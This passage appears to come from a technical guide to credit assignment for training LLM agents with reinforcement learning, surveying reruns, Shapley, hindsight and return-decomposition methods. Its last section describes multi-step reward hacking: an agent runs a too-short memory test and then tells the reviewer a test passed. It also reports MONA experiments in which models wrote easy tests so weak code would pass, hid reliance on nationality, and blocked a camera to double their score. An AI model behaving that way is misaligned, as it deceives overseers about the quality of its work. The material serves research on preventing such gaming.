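Searching a log for interactions will also turn up some patterns by luck. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and a 5% threshold would flag about 61 of them even if the verdicts were random. To account for this, the trainer can shuffle the verdicts among episodes with the same reviewer and type of task, repeat the whole search, and record the largest interaction in units of its standard error. After 1,000 shuffles, a pair in the real data is worth investigating if its interaction, measured in the same units, exceeds the largest one from each of at least 950 shuffles.

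Shuffling removes the effects of single actions as well as pairs. To test for interactions alone, the trainer can fit a model with only single-action effects, generate artificial verdicts from it, and run the same search on those verdicts.

### Changing one action, then both

Reruns avoid the problem of unequal tasks. The trainer restores the project to its state before the earlier action, substitutes an alternative, and lets the agent continue. The trainer then does the same for the later action, and finally for both. If the rest of the agent's work stays the same, the four examples give these results:

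| Example | Original run | Earlier action changed | Later action changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and script | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Mismatched time zones | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Two sufficient faults | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Cache and clearing line | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted |

The credentials and time zone examples give the same results until the trainer changes both actions. When either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, changing one action at a time would make it seem that neither mattered.

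Methods that look for a single decisive step hide such cases, because they return one step even when the cause is a pair. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would have saved the run. It acknowledges that several actions may qualify and follows the benchmark convention of choosing the earliest, which would select the credentials here. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) chooses the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome, which would select the script. *DeFA* has a language model judge which candidate explains the failure most directly.

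*TrajEvolve* (2026) removes actions from an episode to find which were redundant. In one example, a simulated household agent had to put a clean knife on a side table and did so in ten steps. In the first four, it went to two unrelated drawers and opened them. Without the trip to either drawer, the agent could not open that drawer but could still complete the task, so the method labelled all four steps redundant. Removing any of the other six made the task fail. For two of those six, every later action remained possible but the goal was never met, so a test that only checked whether later actions still worked would not have shown that these two were necessary.

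The drawers are also evidence against judging an action by its own record. Huo and colleagues mark an action as positive when the environment replies with a phrase such as "You open", which would reward opening the wrong drawers. The marks are still useful as a supplement. A small model trained with these marks completed 95.3% of household tasks, compared with the 92.7% that the best rival method's own paper reported.

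Removing one action at a time can mislead when two actions can substitute for each other. If the agent had prepared two clean knives, removing either one would not affect the result, so both would look redundant even though the agent needed one. *TrajEvolve* also applies these replays only to successful episodes. For failed episodes, it uses a trained model to locate the first error.

### Separating an action's effect from a new roll of the dice

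A rerun usually changes more than the chosen action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed a web agent's first choice from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose to 0.67 two steps later, so the paper may overstate the difference when it describes the runs as visiting entirely different parts of the website. Still, changing an early action clearly changed the situations the agent faced later.

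After changing one step, researchers handle the later steps in different ways. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step and reruns every later one. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, keeps everything before that point, and reruns the rest. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a conversation but reuses the user's later messages, although the user might have responded differently. *Bridge Evidence* attributes any later difference to the deleted document alone, but language models often make different choices from the same input, so the difference could have arisen without the deletion.

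*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a simulated four-step run to show how misleading this can be. Steps 0 and 2 have no effect. Step 1 retrieves either good or bad information with equal probability, step 3 follows it 90% of the time, and the outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In a run with a perfect outcome of 1, restarting from either the useless step 0 or the decisive step 1 lowers the average outcome to 0.5, because in both cases the agent has to retrieve the information again.

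Reusing the original random draws for the later steps fixes this. The effect of the useless steps becomes exactly zero, while the retrieval keeps its effect of −0.5. But an action with zero effect isn't necessarily harmless. In about one run in ten, step 3 reverses the retrieval, and the retrieval's direct effect then cancels its effect through step 3. Mahale also compared Shah's latest-step rule with choosing the step that had the largest effect under reused randomness. The two rules chose different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale argues that both are defensible, because Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became fixed, while the other finds the action that made the difference.

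Reusing the same randomness in two runs of a language model is difficult once their histories diverge. A trainer can instead rerun the episode from a turn that obviously didn't matter, such as listing a directory, and compare that turn's apparent effect with that of a suspected turn at about the same point. Any difference is better evidence that the suspected turn mattered than its apparent effect alone.

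The measured effect also depends on what replaces the original action. Mahale draws a new action from the same policy instead of deleting the step, because deletion can put the agent in a situation it would never meet. This fails if the agent always makes the same choice, because the new action is the same as the old one and the measured effect is zero. Substituting a plausible alternative, such as test credentials, works whether or not the agent's choices vary.

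Interactions between actions distort these measurements further. Shah points out that when a failure needs two bad steps, holding one of them bad makes the other look fully responsible, so the two effects add up to about twice the true total. If the rerun lets the other step vary instead, both effects can come out near zero. Shah confirmed the overcounting in a simulated run with a known answer, but not on real agents with known causes.

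Twenty reruns of each of the four combinations would require 80 verdicts, which is too many for most reviewers. An automatic check, such as whether the script touched production data, can replace most of these verdicts. The reruns need a copy of the system with simulated tools, especially when they test whether a script deletes customer data.

### How people judge whole episodes

A reward model predicts how a person would judge an agent's behaviour. The usual kind gives each step a reward based only on the current state and action, then adds up the rewards. A *non-Markovian* reward model also takes account of what happened earlier. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the total as

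$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where h is a hidden memory that the function δ updates at every step. The model has to learn both the rewards and the memory from labels on whole episodes.

In one test, reaching a treasure earned points only if the agent had first collected a key. The ordinary model predicted the total with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for a model with memory. In another test, each press of a switch reversed whether the following values counted, so the effect of each press depended on all the previous ones. The ordinary model failed there too.

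These results show that whole-episode labels can reveal interactions, but they don't show that a few dozen labels would be enough. The switch experiment used 5,000 sequences of 10 to 20 steps, and a program supplied exact totals, whereas a reviewer would give a one-word verdict. Early and colleagues also swapped some labels at random to imitate human error. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best memory model did as badly as the ordinary model with correct labels.

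Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human judgements, which they supplied themselves. They compared pairs of short clips of simulated robots, trained reward models on their preferences, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. Their own model has a memory and also learns how much weight each moment deserves. The table gives average scores on three groups of tasks:

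| Reward | Maze navigation | Walking and hopping | Object handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate step rewards | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| With memory, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| With memory, learned weights | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Memory alone helped little in the mazes and hurt in object handling. Adding learned weights doubled the maze score, and the largest weights fell on critical events such as turning toward the goal or flipping over. This suggests that people's judgements depend on context and on a few important moments. However, the same model also did well when a program labelled the clips by adding up step rewards, so some of its advantage comes from a better learning method. A double backflip is a clearer case. A simulated robot learned it from 300 human comparisons, but failed to learn it with the ordinary reward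 model, which had no record of how many rotations the robot had already made.

Many methods still assume that a verdict reflects the sum of step rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and assumes that a higher rating always means a higher discounted total of step rewards. In a study with human raters, the method beat an earlier one that also adds up step rewards, so the comparison doesn't test that assumption.

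A sum can reproduce some interactions if only the order of the ratings matters. Scoring the credentials and the script at −1 each puts episodes with both at −2, below all the others, so the model can rank every episode correctly. But an agent trained on that sum loses a point for loading the credentials alone, which the reviewer never objected to. No sum can rank the time zone combinations correctly. If UTC adds a points at turn 20 and b points at turn 150, the two matching combinations total a + b and 0, and the mismatched ones total a and b. Then b must be positive for a + b to exceed a, but negative for 0 to exceed b.

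With few verdicts, a trainer can add one or two suspected pairs to a simple model by hand, such as "production credentials and clean-up script". Reviewers' comments are the best source of these pairs. For example, the comment "This script is only dangerous because production credentials were loaded" identifies both turns, and the trainer can check the claim with four reruns in a sandbox.

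## Choosing another credit rule when actions interact

Without a critic, a plain trace can't show how two actions interacted in a single episode. Other rules use more information than the order of the turns. They differ mainly in whether they need a project the trainer can rerun, an automatic check, a known answer or thousands of verdicts.

### Rerunning from the action

The reruns used to test for interactions can also be used to assign credit during training. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses them to train models on mathematics. As Zhang describes it, VinePPO stops partway through an answer, samples several continuations, and uses their average reward in place of a critic's estimate. It did better than PPO with an ordinary critic on two sets of problems.

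Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, apply the idea to small teams of language-model agents that communicate through text. Their method, C3, samples n alternatives to one message and continues each of them c times to the end of the task. The credit for alternative j is its average reward minus the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_j = \bar{R}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar{R}_k$$

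This is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if the restart restores everything that affects what happens next. For a coding agent, that includes the repository, the database, the installed packages and any background processes. Chen and colleagues allow for random components that the trainer can redraw, but offer no guarantee if something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn.

Zhang shows how much hidden information can matter. Suppose an unrecorded coin flip decides which of two actions an agent takes, and every episode succeeds. Perhaps one action always works, while the other works only after the flip that leads the agent to choose it. The log would look the same whichever action always works, so no credit rule could identify the better action from the log. Rerunning an episode with the other action could identify it, provided the rerun kept the same flip result.

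Like Mahale's method, C3 draws a replacement from the same policy instead of deleting the original. Chen and colleagues prove that deletion can add an error that more reruns won't reduce. The error is the same for every alternative at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes credit hard to compare between points.

Even with a perfect restart, reruns are noisy. If σ² is the variance of the reward after a given alternative, the rerun noise in one credit has variance

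$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)}$$

With accept-or-reject verdicts, σ² can be as high as 0.25. Comparing two alternatives at one turn with a standard error of 0.1 can then take 50 continuations of each, for a total of 100 verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a two-agent team in which one agent plans a solution to a mathematics problem and the other writes it. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical limit. A critic trained on the same continuations as C3 reached 0.29. Training with C3 raised accuracy on a 500-problem test to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives the whole team one score and 69.3% for a method that uses a critic.

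C3 did much worse at the start of longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and compared the rankings of the alternative opening messages from each half. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The opening agent in the longest chain had little influence on the answer, so the true differences between the alternatives almost disappeared, while the noise only doubled. An early turn in a 200-turn episode could have the same problem, although a choice that stays in the code, like the cache, may not.

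The amount of computation also grows quickly. Testing four alternatives with four continuations each at all 200 turns would take 3,200 reruns. Each rerun repeats only the rest of the episode, so the total is about as much work as 1,600 full episodes. Testing turn 30 alone would take about as much as 14. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists only one method, C3, that explicitly estimates the worth of individual messages in this way, among the 84 papers and systems in its collection as of May 2026.

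Reruns are also uninformative if the agent almost never succeeds. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. When the model continued from just before its first error, it succeeded in 0.07% of attempts, so a few dozen reruns would usually all fail and every alternative would look equally bad.

Yang and colleagues instead gave the model a reference solution, asked it to find the first error in its own attempt, and had it write a better step. Continuations from the new step succeeded 1.56% of the time, compared with 0.17% when the model wrote the step without seeing a reference solution. They then trained the model to write these better steps. A reviewer's comment could provide some of the same information as a reference solution. But correcting only the first error isn't enough if a second, independent fault would also cause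 a rejection.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

When the trainer reruns an episode from one turn, the later actions can change too. To divide the blame within one episode, the trainer can instead replace one action at a time and hold the others fixed. An action's *leave-one-out* credit is the verdict on the original episode minus the verdict with that action replaced by a harmless alternative.

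*Shapley* credit comes from game theory. It adds the actions one by one, records how much each changes the verdict, and averages over every possible order. For two actions A and B,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

where v is the verdict when only the listed actions remain and harmless alternatives replace the rest. The second bracket is leave-one-out credit. The table applies both rules to the credentials and script, which do harm only together, and to the two faults that can each cause a rejection alone. A rejection scores −1 and an acceptance 0.

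| | Credentials and script | Two sufficient faults |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with neither action | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict with either one alone | 0 | −1 |
| Verdict with both | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley credit for each | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) | −1 | +1 |

Leave-one-out assigns full blame to both actions in one case and none to either in the other. Shapley credits always add up to the total change in the verdict, which makes them better for explaining a single rejection. But they are identical in the two cases, even though fixing either action is enough in the credentials and script case, and both actions need fixing in the case with two sufficient faults. The number in the last row distinguishes the cases, so a trainer who gets verdicts on all four combinations should keep it too.

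Training depends on the average update. In the credentials example, leave-one-out credit reproduces the true slopes of −0.1 and −0.5 on average, so its double counting does no harm, whereas Shapley credit halves both slopes.

The difference is larger for the two sufficient faults. With each in 90% of episodes, leave-one-out again gives the true slope of −0.1, which comes from the few episodes where only one fault is present. Shapley gives −0.55, because it also assigns each fault half of the rejection when both are present. The Shapley update would push the agent away from both faults more than five times as hard at the start, when ordinary training is slowest, though it doesn't follow the gradient of the expected verdict. These calculations assume that the agent's later choices don't depend on its earlier ones. If they do, the trainer should let the agent continue freely after the replacement.

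Exact Shapley credit requires a verdict on every combination of actions, which means 4 verdicts for two actions, 32 for five and about 10⁶⁰ for 200. Zhang describes SCAR, which uses sampling to estimate Shapley values for segments of an answer. An agent's episode is harder to divide into separate parts because a turn that edits a file can't run without the turn that created the file. Shapley credit is therefore most practical for two to five suspect actions that the trainer has already identified.

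### Looking back from the outcome

*Hindsight credit* compares how likely an action was at the time with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. If G is the event that the reviewer accepts the change, the ratio for action a in state s is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, G)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

where π is the policy's probability and h is the probability among episodes that end in acceptance. The second equality is Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent chooses the cache half the time, but only a sixth of accepted episodes contain it. The ratio is then 1/3. If the overall chance of acceptance was 60%, the advantage is (ρ − 1) × 0.6 = −0.4, the same figure that a perfect critic would give.

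The trainer can also condition on rejection. In the credentials example, knowing that the reviewer rejected the change doubles the probability that the agent loaded the credentials and multiplies the probability that it then ran the script by ten, so hindsight assigns blame to both actions. It doesn't help with the two sufficient faults, because the rejection rate is already 99% and knowing about a rejection barely changes the probability of either fault. The ratios are 1.01 and 1.

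Estimating h by counting would take many episodes that face the same choice. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates it with the model itself. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each action the agent took. It divides each probability by the average over the episode, limits the result to a fixed range, and uses it to adjust the GRPO advantage. This takes about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

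The division is doubtful because an action's ordinary probability is an average over possible outcomes at one point in the episode, not over different points. Listing a directory is predictable whatever the outcome, so it can score above average without having helped. The log already contains each action's probability when it was taken, and dividing by that would come closer to the ratio in the formula.

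HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the final reward. If a rejection scores 0, the product is 0 at every turn, so the hindsight term can't distinguish turn 30 from the other turns in a rejected change. The method mostly distinguishes between actions in successful episodes.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra model pass. They assume that each action leads to exactly one next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. The ratio is then the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, and the credit is its logarithm:

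$$\ell(s,a) = \log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ is the chance of success, and s′ is the state after the action. A fall in Φ from 60% to 20% gives a credit of −1.10, and so does a fall from 6% to 2%. Because the credit depends on the ratio between the two chances, early progress is visible even when the agent rarely succeeds.

To estimate Φ, GraphHCA collects eight attempts at a task, merges identical states into a graph, and passes the final outcomes back along it. This takes 0.06% of the running time. But the method compares only actions taken from the same state, so a state that occurs once provides no turn-level credit, which rules the method out for a single reviewed pull request. With several attempts, it can capture an interaction if the state description records the earlier action, for example by noting whether production credentials are loaded.

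Both methods used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates for models with 7 billion weights, as each paper reports them:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in the HCAPO paper | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, in the GraphHCA paper | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GraphHCA | 96.9 | 82.4 |

HCAPO beats GRPO by 7.7 points on WebShop, but scores slightly below the GRPO result in the other paper. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier work rather than running it themselves. The ALFWorld gains are larger than any such difference between GRPO results. Zhu and colleagues also tested one part of their rule separately with a smaller model. When they valued each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average one, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

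### Predicting the verdict turn by turn

*Return decomposition* trains a model to predict the final reward from the first part of an episode. RUDDER, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, gives each step the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat{R}(\text{first } t \text{ turns}) - \hat{R}(\text{first } t-1 \text{ turns})$$

This looks like a critic's TD error without discounting. The main difference is that the prediction model is trained directly on final rewards and takes the whole sequence as input, so its prediction at turn 180 can take into account that the agent loaded credentials at turn 12. With perfect predictions, the credentials would get −0.05 and the script −0.90, which are their true advantages. The earlier of the two sufficient faults would get −0.01 and the later one nothing, because a rejection was nearly certain from the start.

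Zhang lists several successors for language models. RED estimates each token's contribution from the internal activity of an existing reward model, and SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress at each step. These methods don't need reruns, but a model trained on 30 verdicts can't be expected to predict the verdict on a new episode from half of it.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a predictor by using a known answer. Their agents search through documents to answer questions. After each search or page view, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer next. If d_k is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after k tool calls, plus a small constant, the next call earns

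$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

An agent earns a credit of 0.69 for halving the remaining gap, whatever the gap's size. The sum of these credits depends only on the start and end of the episode, so the agent can't earn more by adding useless searches.

A search may list the right page without revealing the answer, which the agent sees only when it opens the page later. To give the search some of the credit, TRACE averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This average is a short eligibility trace in forward form. It also lets two documents share credit when neither reveals the answer alone, as long as the agent opens them within two turns of each other.

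On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, training raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 7.2% to 30.0% with GRPO and to 35.6% with TRACE. A larger model reached 36.4% with GRPO and 42.6% with TRACE. The longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tested lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below its score with GRPO. Each comparison of settings used a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

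A pull request has no single correct answer for TRACE to score. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses summaries that the agent writes as it works, citing earlier turns it considers important. If at least two successful attempts cite similar turns and no failed attempt does, those turns get extra credit. If the pattern is reversed, they get extra blame. Self-Credit beat the best rival method on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with a model of 8 billion weights.

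Yin and colleagues say they assume turns contribute independently. In the time zone example, storing times in UTC appears in both accepted and rejected changes, so Self-Credit would treat it as uninformative. It would treat the production credentials the same way.

### Averaging over possible pasts

An ordinary trace credits only the actions that the agent actually took. *Expected eligibility traces*, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2020, credit the actions that usually lead to the current state:

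$$\bar{z}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \bar{z}(s_t)$$

For example, an agent might load production credentials by reading a settings file or by running a login command. If it deletes customer data after reading the file, an expected trace also assigns some blame to the login command, because both actions lead to the same state, with production credentials loaded. This reduces noise, since the learner doesn't need to see an accident after each action.

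An expected trace averages the traces from the different pasts that lead to a state, so it helps only if more than one past leads there. When the state is a language model's whole history, each state has only one past, and the expected trace equals the ordinary one. A shorter description of the state could let different pasts lead to the same state, but the learner would still have to predict a full-sized trace for each state. Expected traces also don't solve the problem of interacting actions, because they spread the same learning signal more evenly without identifying which combination of actions produced it.

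### Following links from checks to actions

Many automatic graders test several conditions and combine the results into one score. A grader for a flight-booking agent might check that the agent completed the booking, stayed within the budget and chose the right route. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate checks to assign credit.

VICT first looks for a small set of checks that explains the outcome. For a success, these are checks whose failure would lower the score, and for a failure, checks whose repair would raise it. It then leaves out one check at a time to measure how much each contributes. These tests change only the list of results that goes into the grader's formula, so they need no reruns. VICT then passes the credit to actions that the log links to each check, such as the action that changed the relevant value or the one that submitted the order. If it finds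 no reliable link, it leaves the ordinary GRPO credit unchanged.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VICT succeeded on 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 81.7% of WebShop tasks. The paper lists success rates of 72.8% on ALFWorld and 56.8% on WebShop for GRPO, and 87.0% and 68.5% for HCAPO.

This method can handle two faults that are each enough to cause rejection, if they fail different checks. Repairing both checks would turn the rejection into an acceptance, but repairing only one would not, so both get full blame. But VICT chooses its set of checks by greedy search. If the grader gives no partial credit, repairing the first check alone gains nothing, and the search may stop before finding the pair.

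Blame is harder to assign in the case of the credentials and script. The failed check would be "customer data is intact", and the log would link it to the script that deleted the data. The credentials would share the blame only if the log also recorded that the script had used them. Li and colleagues caution that a link makes an action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that it caused the outcome.

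If a reviewer comments that "this cache is never cleared", you can use the version history to find the turn that wrote those lines. You can trace failed tests and security scans in the same way, but not a one-word rejection, because it has no separate checks. For a coding project, this tracing may be the easiest improvement on equal credit, because the agent's log already records which turn edited which file.

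### Who judges the reruns

The rules need different things beyond the log and the final verdict:

| Rule | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Hindsight by rescoring (HCAPO) | A model that can score the actions again, and some accepted episodes |
| Hindsight from a graph (GraphHCA) | Several judged attempts at the same task, with recurring states |
| Counterfactual, leave-one-out and Shapley | A project the trainer can restore, and a verdict on every rerun |
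| Return decomposition | Many judged episodes |
| TRACE | A known correct answer |
| Self-Credit | Several judged attempts, and summaries that cite earlier turns |
| VICT | Separate automatic checks, and a record of what each action changed |
| Expected traces | Recurring states and many episodes |

Only return decomposition and hindsight by rescoring can work from ordinary human verdicts alone, and return decomposition needs far more verdicts than most projects have. Reruns are a particular problem because a reviewer who judges five changes a day would need 640 working days to judge the 3,200 reruns that cover every turn.

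The trainer can replace the reviewer with an automatic test, a language model acting as judge, or a model trained on the reviewer's past verdicts. These stand-ins make both random and systematic errors. Suppose the reviewer would accept 60% of the reruns without the cache and 20% of those with it. A stand-in that reverses 10% of acceptances and 10% of rejections would accept 58% and 26% instead. The measured effect shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the trainer needs over 50% more reruns to detect it.

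Systematic errors are worse because more reruns don't reduce them. If the stand-in never detects that a cache lacks a clearing step, turn 30 will appear harmless in every comparison. A stand-in that only adds up step rewards can miss interactions in the same way.

A small test on past verdicts gives only a rough estimate of the stand-in's error rate. If the stand-in agrees with the reviewer on 27 of 30 new episodes, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. Reruns with replaced actions may also look unlike anything the reviewer has judged before. Both problems are reasons to ask the reviewer to judge ten randomly chosen reruns with the suspected action and ten without it, in mixed order and without labels. The trainer can then correct the measured effect by the stand-in's average error in each group. With a 10% error rate, the correction has a standard error of about 14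 points, which is small enough to reveal that the stand-in has completely missed a large effect.

### Choosing a rule

The cut-offs in this table are rough and depend on the project. "Automatic" means a test or a checked stand-in supplies the verdicts.

| Episode length | Verdicts | Cost of a rerun | Suspected interaction | Rule to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A few dozen, human | Too high | Unknown | Equal credit for every turn |
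| Any | A few dozen, human | Too high | A pair named in a comment | Credit for the two named turns |
| Any | Any, with separate checks | Any | Faults that fail different checks | Dependency-based credit |
| Up to 10 turns | Automatic | Low | Unknown | Reruns at every turn |
| 200 turns | Automatic | Low | One suspected turn | Reruns from that turn, about 50 per alternative |
| 200 turns | Automatic | Low | Two to five suspected turns | Every combination of the suspects |
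| Up to 50 turns | Automatic, eight or more attempts per task | Moderate | Effects that show in a recurring state | Hindsight credit from a graph |
| Any | Thousands | Too high | An early action that matters through later ones | Return decomposition |

For the rejected change, the trainer would start with the first row of the table. The trainer would have reason to use dependency-based credit if the reviewer left a comment or a memory test failed, and could test turn 30 directly if the project were easy to copy.

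### Planting a known fault

Before using a new rule for training, the trainer can check whether it finds a fault whose location is already known. The steps are:

1. Choose about 20 accepted episodes and restore each to a known turn, some early and some late.
2. Replace the action there with a faulty one, such as adding a cache without a clearing step.
3. Let the agent finish the task, and keep the episode only if the fault survives and the test or reviewer rejects the result.
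4. Apply the credit rule without telling it where the fault is, and record how many turns receive more blame than the planted one.

Ranking turns at random would put the planted fault among the five most blamed in 2.5% of 200-turn episodes. In a set of 20 episodes, this would happen three or more times by luck in only about one set in 80, so that result would show that the rule's rankings carry some information about where the fault is. But a rule worth using should find most of the faults. If it finds those at turn 190 and misses those at turn 30, it is mainly favouring recent turns.

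The trainer should also plant pairs of actions that do harm only together and, in separate episodes, pairs in which either action is enough to cause the harm. A rule that passes with single faults may fail with either kind of pair. In some other episodes, the trainer should replace an action with a harmless one, to measure how often the rule assigns blame to a turn only because it was changed. This check matters most for rules that use the model's own probabilities, since an action written by the trainer may be unusual text for the model. Planting faulty actions that the agent itself sometimes produces reduces this problem.

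Equal credit always fails this test because it ranks every turn the same, but it can still be right on average. To compare it fairly with another rule, the trainer can plant the fault in a random half of a larger set of episodes and measure how many verdicts each rule needs before training makes the faulty action clearly less likely.

A similar check works after training. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that mixes whole-episode and turn-level credit in proportions chosen for each turn. An agent trained this way succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks. When the researchers took the scores that set the proportions and shuffled them among the turns of each episode, success fell to 88.5%, below the 93.1% from the best fixed mixture. If shuffling a rule's credits makes no difference, the rule's benefit must come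 from something other than finding the right turns.

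## Deciding how far back credit should travel when verdicts can be gamed

An accurate credit rule finds the actions that led to the verdict. If some of those actions misled the reviewer, the rule strengthens them too. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designers didn't want. In *multi-step* reward hacking, an early action that often looks harmless sets up a later one that raises the score.

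### One set-up step and one pay-off step

Suppose the agent has again chosen a cache that is never cleared. At turn 40, it tests memory use for either an hour or ten seconds. The hour-long test exposes the leak, which the agent then fixes in 40% of episodes, and the reviewer accepts only the changes from those episodes. The ten-second test passes, and the leak remains.

At turn 200 the agent writes its description. The reviewer accepts 90% of the leaking changes if the description says that a memory test passed, and 40% if it doesn't. The agent makes each choice half the time, so a short test leads to acceptance in 65% of episodes and a long one in 40%, although the short test never leads to a sound change. The table shows the gaps in average credit:

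| Credit rule | Turn 40: short test minus long test | Turn 200: mentioning the short test minus leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every turn | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Decay factor of 0.95, no critic | +0.00007 | +0.50 |
| λ = 0, with a critic that predicts the verdict accurately | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| An overseer's approval at turn 40, the verdict at turn 200 | −0.30 | +0.50 |

The last row assumes an overseer who rates the long test 0.8 and the short one 0.5 before either has run.

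Under equal credit, the two choices reinforce each other. Once the agent always mentions the test, acceptance after a short test rises to 90%, and the gap at turn 40 doubles to +0.50. A short trace without a critic nearly removes that incentive but doesn't teach the agent to run the long test. All four rules reward the misleading sentence at turn 200 because it comes right before the verdict.

### How MONA trains each step

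Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent multi-step hacks that no one can detect. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method has four parts:

1. The trainer divides the episode into steps small enough for an overseer to judge, such as single turns.
2. The agent takes a step and receives any reward that the environment gives for it.
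3. The overseer, a person or a model, rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out.
4. The trainer updates the agent on the sum of that reward and that rating, for that step alone.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

This is different from setting λ to zero. The credit for a step is then its TD error, which includes the critic's forecast of the verdict. If the critic has learned that short tests lead to acceptance, the short test earns credit at once, as the third row of the table shows. Under MONA, the credit is

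$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + a_t - b(s_t)$$

where a_t is the overseer's approval, and b is a baseline that predicts only r_t + a_t. In effect, the trainer sets γ to zero between steps, both in the agent's credit and in the critic's training targets, and λ then has no effect. The tokens within a turn can still share that turn's credit in full.

A fading trace isn't a cut-off either, because some of the verdict still reaches distant set-up steps.

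### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In two of the tests, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the second step reached the first.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The appendix to *MONA* lists 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests.

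The second task was to judge loan applications. The model first summarized an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

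The ordinary model scored higher than that while almost never triggering the penalty. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality in the applications sharply lowered its score. The MONA model's score stayed close to 0.4, and the same change didn't affect it. The penalty may not have caused the concealment, because the ordinary model also hid nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

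The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's released data, that the ordinary agent hacked the reward by blocking the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked the reward in 0% of episodes and did the intended task in 99.9%.

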